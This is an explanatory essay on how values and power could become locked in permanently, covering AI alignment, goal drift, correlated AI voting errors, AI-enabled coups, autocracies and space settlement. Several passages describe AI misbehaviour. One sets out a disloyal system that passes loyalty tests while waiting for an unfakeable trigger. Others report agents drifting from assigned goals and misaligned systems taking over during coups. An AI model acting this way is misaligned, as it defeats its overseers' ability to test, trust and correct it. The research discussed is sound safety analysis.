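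The calculation fails if one event can destroy every copy. Ord estimated the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or roughly one in a million per year. If every such catastrophe destroyed all the copies, losing them this way would be 100 trillion times as likely as losing them to ten separate accidents, and adding more copies wouldn't help. Finnveden and colleagues respond that asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly through dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants. An AI civilisation with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could wait for the dust to clear. Very large asteroids could melt the Earth's surface, but they are much rarer.

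### Building AI that acts on them

An accurate record of some values is no use without AI that acts on them, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced AI system will pursue the goals its designers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires only an easier version of it:

- AI at about human level would be enough, so nobody would need to align superintelligence.
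- The aligned systems could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals.
- The systems' values would only have to be similar to the founders' values. A ruler might prefer a slightly inaccurate successor that never dies to a long line of heirs, each a little different from the last.

An institution could test an AI system's loyalty more easily than a person's, because it could run copies of the system through thousands of simulated crises. A disloyal system might still behave well in tests and wait for a signal that no tester could fake, such as a pair of prime numbers whose product is a certain enormous number. The system could check such a pair instantly, but the testers might have no way of finding it. The institution would then need tools for reading a system's goals from its internal computations, or it would have to supervise the system whenever it encountered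 something that unusual.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that people may not solve alignment in time, but they expect that misaligned AI systems would then more probably end up in control than leave humanity free to change course. Failure to solve alignment would therefore prevent people from choosing which values to preserve, but it would be unlikely to keep the future open.

### Preventing drift

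Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it can't prevent an AI system from changing its values by correctly processing something new. A system that manages anything important has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, some of what it learns may alter them. The meaning of its concepts may also shift. Suppose the system has to protect democracy, and voters later gain the ability to copy themselves. It must then decide whether a million copies get a million votes, which may change its idea of democracy.

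Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution should give the most power to the systems that have changed the least. It could reset systems doing routine work to a well-tested state as often as it liked. An AI working as an engineer would need to learn and think for a long time, but copies that had thought about the problem much less could check each design before anyone used it. For important decisions, the institution could start up the original stored mind, tell it only what it needed to know, and follow its ruling. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court disagreed about the Constitution. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that treating the systems this way would raise severe ethical problems if they could suffer, though unscrupulous founders might do it anyway.

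*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea of clean resets. In its experiment, AI agents managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from colleagues and others urged them to cut emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted towards cutting emissions, while the newer models kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps. In a further test, newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and could see its record. Several that had not drifted when they started fresh now continued its drift, and some of these apparently identified the correct goal but still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the different versions of the experiment.

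A newly started AI judge knows nothing about the case, and the system that briefs it may be one whose values have already drifted. Finnveden and colleagues propose starting several copies, giving each a different summary, and letting some copies advise on how to brief the others.

How the founders put the values into the system may also matter. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models and found that they readily dropped instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, but rarely broke instructions that supported those values. The models broke instructions more often as their working context grew. Founders would therefore do better to train values into a system than to put them in its instructions. These were short experiments with present-day models, and they provide no estimate of how fast an AGI designed for stability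 would drift over a thousand years.

### Voting and shared causes

Some drift will be random, and an institution can reduce its effect by having several AI systems vote. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of having drifted, independently of the others. Among three systems, the probability that exactly two have drifted is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the probability that all three have is 0.1%, so a majority vote goes wrong 2.8% of the time. With five systems, the error rate falls to 0.86%, and each additional pair cuts it to about a third of its previous value.

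Voting is much less effective if something can make all the systems drift at once. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model in which all the voters occasionally switch to a different error rate together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the systems encounter an argument so persuasive that each has a 90% chance of drifting. The rest of the time, each has a 5.8% chance, so the overall chance for any one system is still 10%.

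| Number of systems voting | Wrong majority, independent drift | Wrong majority, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 101 | practically 0% | 5.0% |

Adding voters can never bring the last column below 5%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the persuasive argument gave each system only a 40% chance of drifting, a large enough vote would still almost always give the right answer.

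Current AI models share many of their errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. They measured the correlation between the models' mistakes due to a common factor, on a scale from 0 (independence) to 1 (the voters are in effect one voter). The correlation averaged about 0.6 for pairs of models from different families and had a median of 1.00 for repeated answers from the same model. In their mathematical model, the error of an unlimited number of voters falls only to Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ), where *p* is one voter's accuracy, ρ is this correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is 90% accurate and the correlation is 0.58, the error cannot fall below about 4.6%.

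In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

Although these mistakes concern facts and law rather than values, they suggest a dilemma for anyone choosing the voters. Copies of the original mind have the values closest to the founders', but they also share nearly all of its weaknesses. Separately built systems would share fewer of those weaknesses, but their values would differ from the start. Models from separate companies may not stay very different, either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer and when they were more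 accurate.

A shared cause may be hard to notice. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers told one model to show a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes this effect and attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. If that explanation is right, an institution could avoid the problem by training its systems without LoRA. Otherwise, systems that learned from one another's output could drift together without anyone finding anything wrong in the data.

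Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting to correct only drift that is effectively random. For systematic drift, they rely on less-informed versions of the systems, which could examine the others' conclusions and raise the alarm. This would catch an argument that corrupts any system that studies it closely, but not a flaw already in the stored mind, because every reset would restore the flaw.

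### Cases the founders did not foresee

Over millions of years, cases will arise that nobody thought of when writing the rules, and AI systems already disagree about what written rules require. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each pair agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Most of the disagreements arose because the models interpreted the principles differently, not because one had missed something.

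More detailed rules may not solve the problem. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models classify passages from legal texts by whether an automated checker could verify them. Adding a decision procedure and worked examples reduced the share of passages in the EU's AI Act on which the models disagreed by 31 percentage points, but it did not make their classifications more accurate.

A stored mind would do better than a text because it could be asked about new cases, but its answer might depend on the order in which it heard the arguments. Finnveden and colleagues think a single central judge could deal with this. If the values give no clear answer, the judge picks one and everyone follows it. This keeps the institution united, so wrong or arbitrary rulings don't threaten its survival. But they do affect what it preserves, and after enough of them the institution might remain stable but do things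 that would have horrified its founders.

A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid hard cases altogether. It could choose a safe but inferior option, build simple AI systems to recognise troubling arguments, and never look at those arguments again. It could also stop philosophical research, or even all technological and social change. An institution that prevented scrutiny in these ways could indefinitely keep values that people would reject if they examined them.

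Institutions that kept reflecting might all arrive at the same values if there are moral truths that any careful thinker eventually discovers. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their claim would then be false for institutions open to philosophy, since these could not stay loyal to many different sets of values. It would still hold for institutions that refused to reflect. Convergence would be good news for supporters of a long reflection, provided that nobody had already prevented the reflection.

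### Enemies and decay

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if the AI systems remain loyal, a dominant institution could defeat any rebellion, because it would need nothing from the rest of the population and could watch everyone in it. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, on one estimate. Assigning a human-level AI to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would then cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. After one decade at the faster rate, or a little over three at the slower one, the surveillance would cost less than $2.5 trillion a year, which would probably be cheap for an economy transformed by AGI.

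The institution might need far less surveillance than this. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could allow free speech, and even let voters change its policies, without allowing a revolution. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world. They also treat aliens as a possible threat, but don't expect anyone to meet them for billions of years.

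The dominant institution could be an alliance or an elected world government rather than a dictatorship. MacAskill adds that two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI systems to enforce it, as long as each could verify what the other had built. Such a treaty could bind both countries indefinitely even if neither dominated the world.

Robin Hanson doubts that any of these bodies would stay the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Another post, *Will World Government Rot?*, describes how software rots even though it doesn't age. Each hurried change makes the parts of a program more dependent on one another, which makes the next change more expensive, until the owners throw the program away and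 write a new one. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, and older firms grow more slowly.

States may show the same pattern. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) examined 324 states over five thousand years and found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so a few lasted for millennia. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, explains in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that whether they bring down a state depends on conditions inside it.

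Hanson is right that immortality doesn't guarantee stability, but Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on immortality alone. They also propose regularly restarting AIs and checking their motives, which a firm can't do with its founder or employees. These measures deal directly with changing values. They would help less with growing incompetence, because an institution can restore its original goals and still be stuck with a tangle of procedures that it needs in order to function. Whether this would end the lock-in depends largely on rivals. A badly run firm usually disappears because customers go to a better one, but a badly run world government with no rivals might survive and keep the same values while its population became poorer.

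### Routes that need no such institution

MacAskill describes several other developments that could make values last, the most familiar being the end of ageing, through medicine or by moving minds onto computers. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even that might not work. Finnveden and colleagues warn that human desires are partly selfish, so each copy would want its own happiness and might fight the others for it. Long lives could also preserve values without a dictator. If the same few thousand politicians and business owners, or the same voters, held power for thousands of years, their opinions from the century when ageing ended could matter for all that time.

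People could also choose the values of those who come after them. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, whose preferences their designers will select, and parents may one day be able to do the same for their children. A dictator could use this to create a population that sincerely loved the regime and did not need to be watched. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If morality advances in the same way, loving parents who made sure their children shared their principles could end moral progress even without a dictator.

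Adults may eventually be able to edit their own minds too. A religious believer might choose a certainty that no evidence could shake, or a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. Some changes would remove any reason to undo them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire. Social pressure might be enough to bring about such changes, even without a dictator. Few people today would object to a neighbour who made themselves permanently incapable of racism, and other communities would consider different thoughts unacceptable. These changes would greatly affect the long-run future only if the people who changed themselves also kept power for a very long time.

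Technological maturity is the point at which a civilisation has invented nearly everything it ever will. Reaching it would end the upheavals that new inventions cause. The printing press, for example, could upset the Catholic Church because nobody in 1450 had planned for it. Better forecasting would also help whoever was in charge to avoid mistakes. These changes would stabilise a democracy as much as a dictatorship, so maturity would not itself determine which values last. Upheavals should become rarer well before maturity, as fewer important inventions remain.

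## How temporary power can become permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument starts from a dominant institution that already controls the world. No ruler today is nearly that secure. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill argues that a ruler might not need to be, because they can use a short period in power to secure a longer one.

MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. In that time they make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, and during those 20 they find the means to stay for another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The leaders' control can also widen, since a group that at first only keeps itself in office may later start to lock in particular laws.

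The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity, since AGI could arrive within decades. The founders of the United States may even have done so without knowing it. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form since the eighteenth century and could last far longer if the United States developed superintelligence first and built AI-run institutions based on those values.

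### The arithmetic of staying in power

If the risk of losing power is *r*₁ in the first stage, *r*₂ in the second, and so on, the chance of never losing power is the product (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)… If no single stage is certain to end the regime, this product stays above zero only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

| Risk in the first four stages | Survive 10 stages | Survive 100 stages | Last for ever |
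|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 11% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% (a half, a third, a quarter of the first) | 54% | 34% | 0% |
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% (halving each time) | 65% | 65% | 65% |

About 35% of the regimes in the last row eventually fall, and nine tenths of those fall in the first three stages, which cover the first 70 years in MacAskill's example. Opponents are unlikely to remove a regime that survives this period.

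To halve the risk in each stage, the regime must cut its annual risk by about three quarters, because each stage is twice as long as the one before. The annual risk has to fall from 2.2% in the first stage to 0.5% in the second and 0.13% in the third. Any danger that the regime cannot reduce will eventually end it. A steady 0.1% annual chance of a successful coup would hardly matter in the first decade, but the tenth stage lasts 5,120 years, and the regime would have only a 0.6% chance of surviving it. Ord's existential security depends on the same mathematics, applied to humanity instead of a regime.

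A regime can also last for thousands of years without reaching escape velocity. Ten stages add up to 10,230 years, so even in the first row of the table, 11% of regimes would last longer than all of recorded history.

MacAskill expects many rulers to try to make their power permanent. Power is useful for almost any goal, and a ruler who gives it up may see a hated rival take it. A committed democrat might think it reckless to leave open the chance of a fascist government, and a fascist would feel the same about democracy. If medicine could extend rulers' lives indefinitely, they would also have a selfish reason to keep power.

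### Two early statements

The end point of this process is a "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, and that surveillance and mind control might keep it stable forever.

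Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, since it could end arms races and stop a destructive scramble for space. The main risk is that it turns out badly. When a single country adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake it, its people can emigrate, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad singleton would have none of these remedies unless it had deliberately kept different societies within it.

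Caplan's view of succession in communist states is part of a wider argument about totalitarianism. In a 2005 Econlib post, he asked whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck, and concluded that they face a dilemma. To last, they need future leaders who still believe in the system. But while freer countries exist, they must either expose those leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. A world government would remove this dilemma because there would be no freer countries to learn from or fall behind. Technology that solved the problem of succession would also remove it.

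Caplan later estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He repeated this figure in a 2008 Econlib post, where he admitted it involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out that such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate external rivals, internal resistance and social change, which it calls "a tall order".

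### How a small lead could grow

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into one, because a country with better AI could use it to improve its AI faster. A 10% lead stays at 10% when two economies grow at the same steady rate, but it widens if an economy's growth rate rises with its size. For example, if growth is proportional to size, so that an economy of size 1 grows at 10% a year and one of size 2 at 20%, a country that starts at 1.1 will initially grow at 11% a year while a rival that starts at 1 grows at 10%.

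| Year | Rival | Leader | Leader's size relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

In this model, the leader's output becomes infinite about a month after year 9, so something must slow its growth before then. If that happens in year 5, the rival is only a little behind and can catch up by copying, but if it doesn't happen until year 9, the rival may no longer be able to defend itself.

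Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether a country could become dominant through economic growth, without aggression or breaking international rules. It concludes that the leading country in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so. The analysis does not cover the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. A reader's comment on the paper argues that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. That condition may be hard to meet, since a country that expects to be permanently powerless has a strong reason to act early.

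Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note, describes how the first organisation to build AGI could become a world government without planning to. Someone has to decide whom the AGI will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. The board would then share its power only if it chose to.

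The same note lists several things that could prevent this. The intelligence explosion might be slow, or the project might depend on outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely to end up in control, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. A government is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold the components needed to make advanced chips until it shared its AI.

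### Orders that nobody has to agree to carry out

Loyal AI systems could help a ruler gain power as well as keep it. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it would otherwise need.

Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if 20 commanders all obey it, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that they all obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of a single AI system command the units instead, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance is close to 90%. Human officers influence one another, which is why coups sometimes succeed. But a plotter has to sound them out one by one, and any of them might report the plot.

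A ruler who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters could not easily use humans to keep the AI systems in check while those systems seized power, so such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take over for themselves. This risk might deter a careful plotter.

Power could also become concentrated legally, in response to a real danger. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring new threats, such as biological weapons that many people could make. Widespread surveillance would help prevent such attacks, but it would also help those in charge stay in power. Opponents would find it hard to object to the surveillance because the danger would be real. Caplan worried more about exaggerated dangers, and thought that fear of doomsday could be used to justify a world government that later turned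 totalitarian.

Parliaments have granted temporary powers that outlasted their time limits. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament for four years. During that time Hitler banned every other party, removing those who might have refused to renew the law, as in MacAskill's example. The regime extended the law in 1937, 1939 and 1943.

### How long autocracies last

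Most autocracies have not come close to making their power permanent. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), the political scientist Barbara Geddes found that military regimes since the Second World War had lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23.

Most autocrats forced from power have been removed by members of their own regime. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after 1945. Insiders, such as ministers or army officers, removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. AI systems that replaced officers and security chiefs would therefore remove the largest danger these leaders faced. Foreign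 intervention would remain a danger, but it accounted for only about 5% of the cases.

Autocracy often continues after an autocrat loses power. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) that fewer than half of the leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 ended the regime, and that more than half of the regimes that ended were replaced by another autocracy. A country can therefore have several dictators in a row without its people gaining a say in who governs them.

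A few regimes have lasted much longer than average. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020) finds that, among all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015, those that began in violent social revolution were especially durable. Communist rule in the Soviet Union lasted 74 years, and the party that grew out of the Mexican Revolution governed for most of the twentieth century. Even these regimes lasted far less than the thousand years in Caplan's estimate.

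Whether a regime becomes less likely to fall as it ages matters more for escape velocity. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle found in *Of Time and Power* (1991) that leaders who had been in office for a long time were less likely to lose power. This pattern could appear even if no ruler ever became safer, so it may not support MacAskill. Suppose half of all new rulers have a 30% risk of falling each year and the other half have a 5% risk. The average risk starts at 17.5%. After ten years, nearly all the high-risk rulers have gone and the average for those who remain is about 6%, though no ruler's own risk has changed.

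Some risks may grow over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression protects a dictator today but makes losing power later more dangerous. The dictator therefore picks subordinates for loyalty over competence, which leaves nobody who can prevent a terrible decision, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union or Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. Advanced AI could weaken this mechanism by giving a ruler advisers that are both competent and loyal, though the ruler would still have to listen to them.

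### Hungary in 2026

In August 2025, MacAskill named six countries where political leaders had recently entrenched and extended their power: Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus. Alexander Lukashenko had ruled Belarus since 1994, Vladimir Putin had led Russia for a quarter of a century, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had led Turkey since 2003, and Xi Jinping had led China since 2012. India fit less well, because Narendra Modi's party had lost its outright majority in 2024 and governed in coalition.

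Viktor Orbán had won four elections in a row since 2010 and had rewritten Hungary's constitution and electoral law, but he lost power in the election of 12 April 2026. His coalition won 38.6% of the vote and Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2%, according to the final count in CGTN's *NEO confirms landslide Tisza Party victory in Hungary election* (2026). Turnout was a record, and Orbán congratulated Magyar after the preliminary results.

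Orbán's defences had held against a divided opposition, but they then helped a united one. *Elections in Hungary* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, explains that the electoral system gives the winning party extra seats. Tisza therefore won 141 of the 199 seats with 53% of the vote. This was more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution and the special laws that Orbán's party, Fidesz, had protected.

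In June 2026, Hungary's new parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past service toward the limit, which bars Orbán from returning to the post, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). In July it passed an amendment to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán appointee who could have delayed new laws by sending them to the Constitutional Court. The amendment passed by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the vote, according to AP's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). AP's *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026) reports that Sulyok signed it the day before the deadline and protested that the government had trampled on the separation of powers.

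A new majority that removes its opponents' appointees could go on to entrench itself. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that Human Rights Watch thought Hungary's constitutional changes recalled the Fidesz era. But the amendment to remove the president also reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority to change, which will make it easier for a later government to undo Tisza's work.

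Hungary's election is good evidence that 16 years of entrenchment can fail, even when the government has changed the rules in its own favour. But Hungary was an EU member with about €18 billion in frozen EU funds to recover, and officials counted the votes honestly enough for the opposition to win. Because Orbán accepted the result, nobody found out what the police and army would have done if he had refused to go.

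### Could a dominant institution arise at all?

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that the literature on lock-in pays too little attention to political institutions. They point out that nothing in history has met Finnveden and colleagues' definition of a dominant institution. Liberal democracies have regular elections, separated powers and individual rights, which all help to prevent one. If AGI emerges in such countries, Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for it to produce a dominant institution.

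Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might jointly set up an institution with detailed goals and the means to defend itself. Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups with different values would agree to this, since democratic systems are meant to prevent anyone from consolidating power permanently. People who want to bargain can already use contracts, laws and elections, which bind them for limited periods, and they may not want anything stronger.

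This reply is persuasive about a permanent agreement made in calm conditions, but less so about a decisive lead, which requires no consent from the countries left behind. Elections and courts restrain a government at home, but they do little to protect foreigners. Nineteenth-century Britain had a parliament and independent courts while it ruled an empire whose subjects had no vote in British elections. History is also limited evidence, because no past ruler could have replaced an army with machines.

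Domestic checks on power depend on people willing to enforce them. An election removes a president only if soldiers and officials obey the winner, and a court ruling against the government works only if the police and civil servants comply. Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, which holds that leaders serve whichever group they need to stay in power. In a democracy, that group is about half of the voters, so leaders provide things that benefit nearly everyone, such as roads and schools. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why this should change in the far future. But it would change if a leader could ignore a lost election. The group that mattered might then shrink to the few people who could give orders to the AI systems, and the theory predicts that the leader would favor them at everyone else's expense.

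Goldstein and Salib suggest some replacements for the human checks. AI agents may have their own goals, which would bring them into conflict with rulers, and if they had little wealth, they might want redistribution as much as poor people do. New technology could also give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, so leaders might have more to fear from the public than they do today. But AI agents can check rulers only if they are not fully loyal, and agents strong enough to restrain a dictator might not respect human voters' wishes either. Better-armed citizens would bring other dangers, and a frightened public might well support more surveillance.

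Citizens' best alternative is to own the AI systems that do most of the work. The state would then depend on them for tax revenue, and they could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers strike today. If a single company owned all the AI instead, voters could tax or expropriate it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the opposite outcome, a tail risk in which AGI radically concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions.

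However, ownership protects citizens less than labour does. A government that jails all striking workers has nobody to do the work, but if owners switched off their data centres, a government with loyal automated police could seize the machines and switch them back on. Broad ownership would therefore protect citizens only while the police and army still obeyed the law.

The objection holds if AI soldiers and officials are built to follow the constitution. They could refuse an illegal order more reliably than people do, since nobody could bribe them or threaten their families, and every copy would refuse together. The legislature and courts would need a way to check what the systems had been trained to obey, and no office could be allowed to retrain them alone. A leader who wanted a personally loyal army would oppose these rules, so a country would have to adopt them while it still had enough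 human soldiers and officials to enforce them.

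## First claims on resources in space

Settling space is the standard example of an irreversible step because the settlers soon pass beyond anyone's reach. If a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and its owners change their minds a year later, their radio message will take 99 years to catch up with it. If the probe does not respond to the message, no ship sent after it at the same speed will ever catch it.

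Distance also makes later agreements harder. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, it could become far harder for all of humanity to agree on anything, such as a ban on a powerful weapon. Eventually the expansion of the universe will carry distant galaxies so far apart that no signal can pass between them, making agreement impossible. A long reflection that began after the settlers had left might bind only the people who stayed behind.

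### Six hours of sunlight

Such a departure might need surprisingly little energy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy. They were asking why we see no aliens, which is more puzzling if travel between galaxies is easy. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task.

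"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes a 30-gram payload that can build copies of itself, and much else, from the material of an asteroid. An acorn weighing about a gram already does something similar. The probe would need a rocket to stop at its destination, and the fuel would weigh far more than the payload. A probe with a fusion rocket, travelling at 80% of the speed of light, would weigh 15 tonnes at launch. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, would accelerate it with 50% efficiency.

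A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun supplies the power by turning a third of the sunlight into usable energy. Machines build the swarm from material mined on Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up exponentially and uses up the planet in 31 years.

A 15-tonne probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light has about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies would take 1.52 billion probes, with a combined kinetic energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a sixth of that (a third times a half) ends up in the probes. At that rate, supplying the energy for all the probes would take about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

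| Rocket for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launches would take less time than has passed since the last ice age, even with the very conservative 1980 design in the last column. The journeys themselves would last up to billions of years.

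Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, each probe would weigh about 300 times as much at launch, though the launches would still take only about six days. Dust is a worse problem, because the number of probes needed rises exponentially with its density. At 99% of the speed of light, about 31 probes must set out for the farthest galaxies for one to arrive. With ten times as much dangerous dust, about 700 trillion would have to set out. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that this would make it hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

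The calculation gives no timeline. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the key technologies within a few millennia, while MacAskill thinks that widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. Because the launches take so little energy, a group with a thousandth of the collectors could send the fusion probes in about eight months. A government that feared such an escape would have a reason to send "police probes" everywhere first, even if it had no other use for the galaxies. The probes also fly straight to their targets, so nearly every star is only two or three rounds of copying away from the launchers, whose values would have few chances to change on the way.

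### Why the first owners might keep what they claim

A stronger latecomer might still take a star from whoever got there first. That would be difficult under defence-dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them. On Earth, defence-dominance has always been temporary. Castles protected their owners until attackers had good cannon, and trenches protected soldiers until armies learned to use tanks.

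In a conflict between star systems, the defender would have a star's entire energy output and years to prepare, while the attacker would have to bring everything across light years and then slow down. The attacker's speed also makes it fragile, so a defender might only need to scatter dust in its path. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light hits a dust grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram with the energy of a grenade.

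However, destroying a settlement could be much easier than capturing it. A one-kilogram projectile at that speed carries as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the largest bomb ever tested. If it came from ten light years away, the defenders would see the launch only about five weeks before impact. A planet can't dodge, though millions of scattered collectors would be harder to destroy. An attacker who could not seize a star might still extort something from its owner by threatening to destroy its settlements. Nobody knows which side would have the advantage once both had the best possible technology.

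MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, and remain so at technological maturity, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. Some owners might sell or give away their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. This could happen without any single power dominating the others.

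### Three ways to hand out the stars

MacAskill considers three ways to allocate resources in space: first come, first served; an auction; and some principled procedure, such as agreed shares. Suppose the first allocates stars in proportion to launch capacity, the second in proportion to wealth, and the third equally to every person. A hypothetical world of three groups shows how much each group's share depends on the method.

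| | First come (launch capacity) | Auction (wealth) | Equal shares (population) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket builders | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Investors | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Allocating resources in space on a first-come, first-served basis preserves the power of whoever leads in technology when settlement begins. An auction preserves the power of the rich, although they have to pay, and the organisers could divide the proceeds among everyone. Dividing the resources by an agreed formula favours whoever has the most influence over the formula. If everyone gets an equal share, there still needs to be a rule for counting people who copy their own minds.

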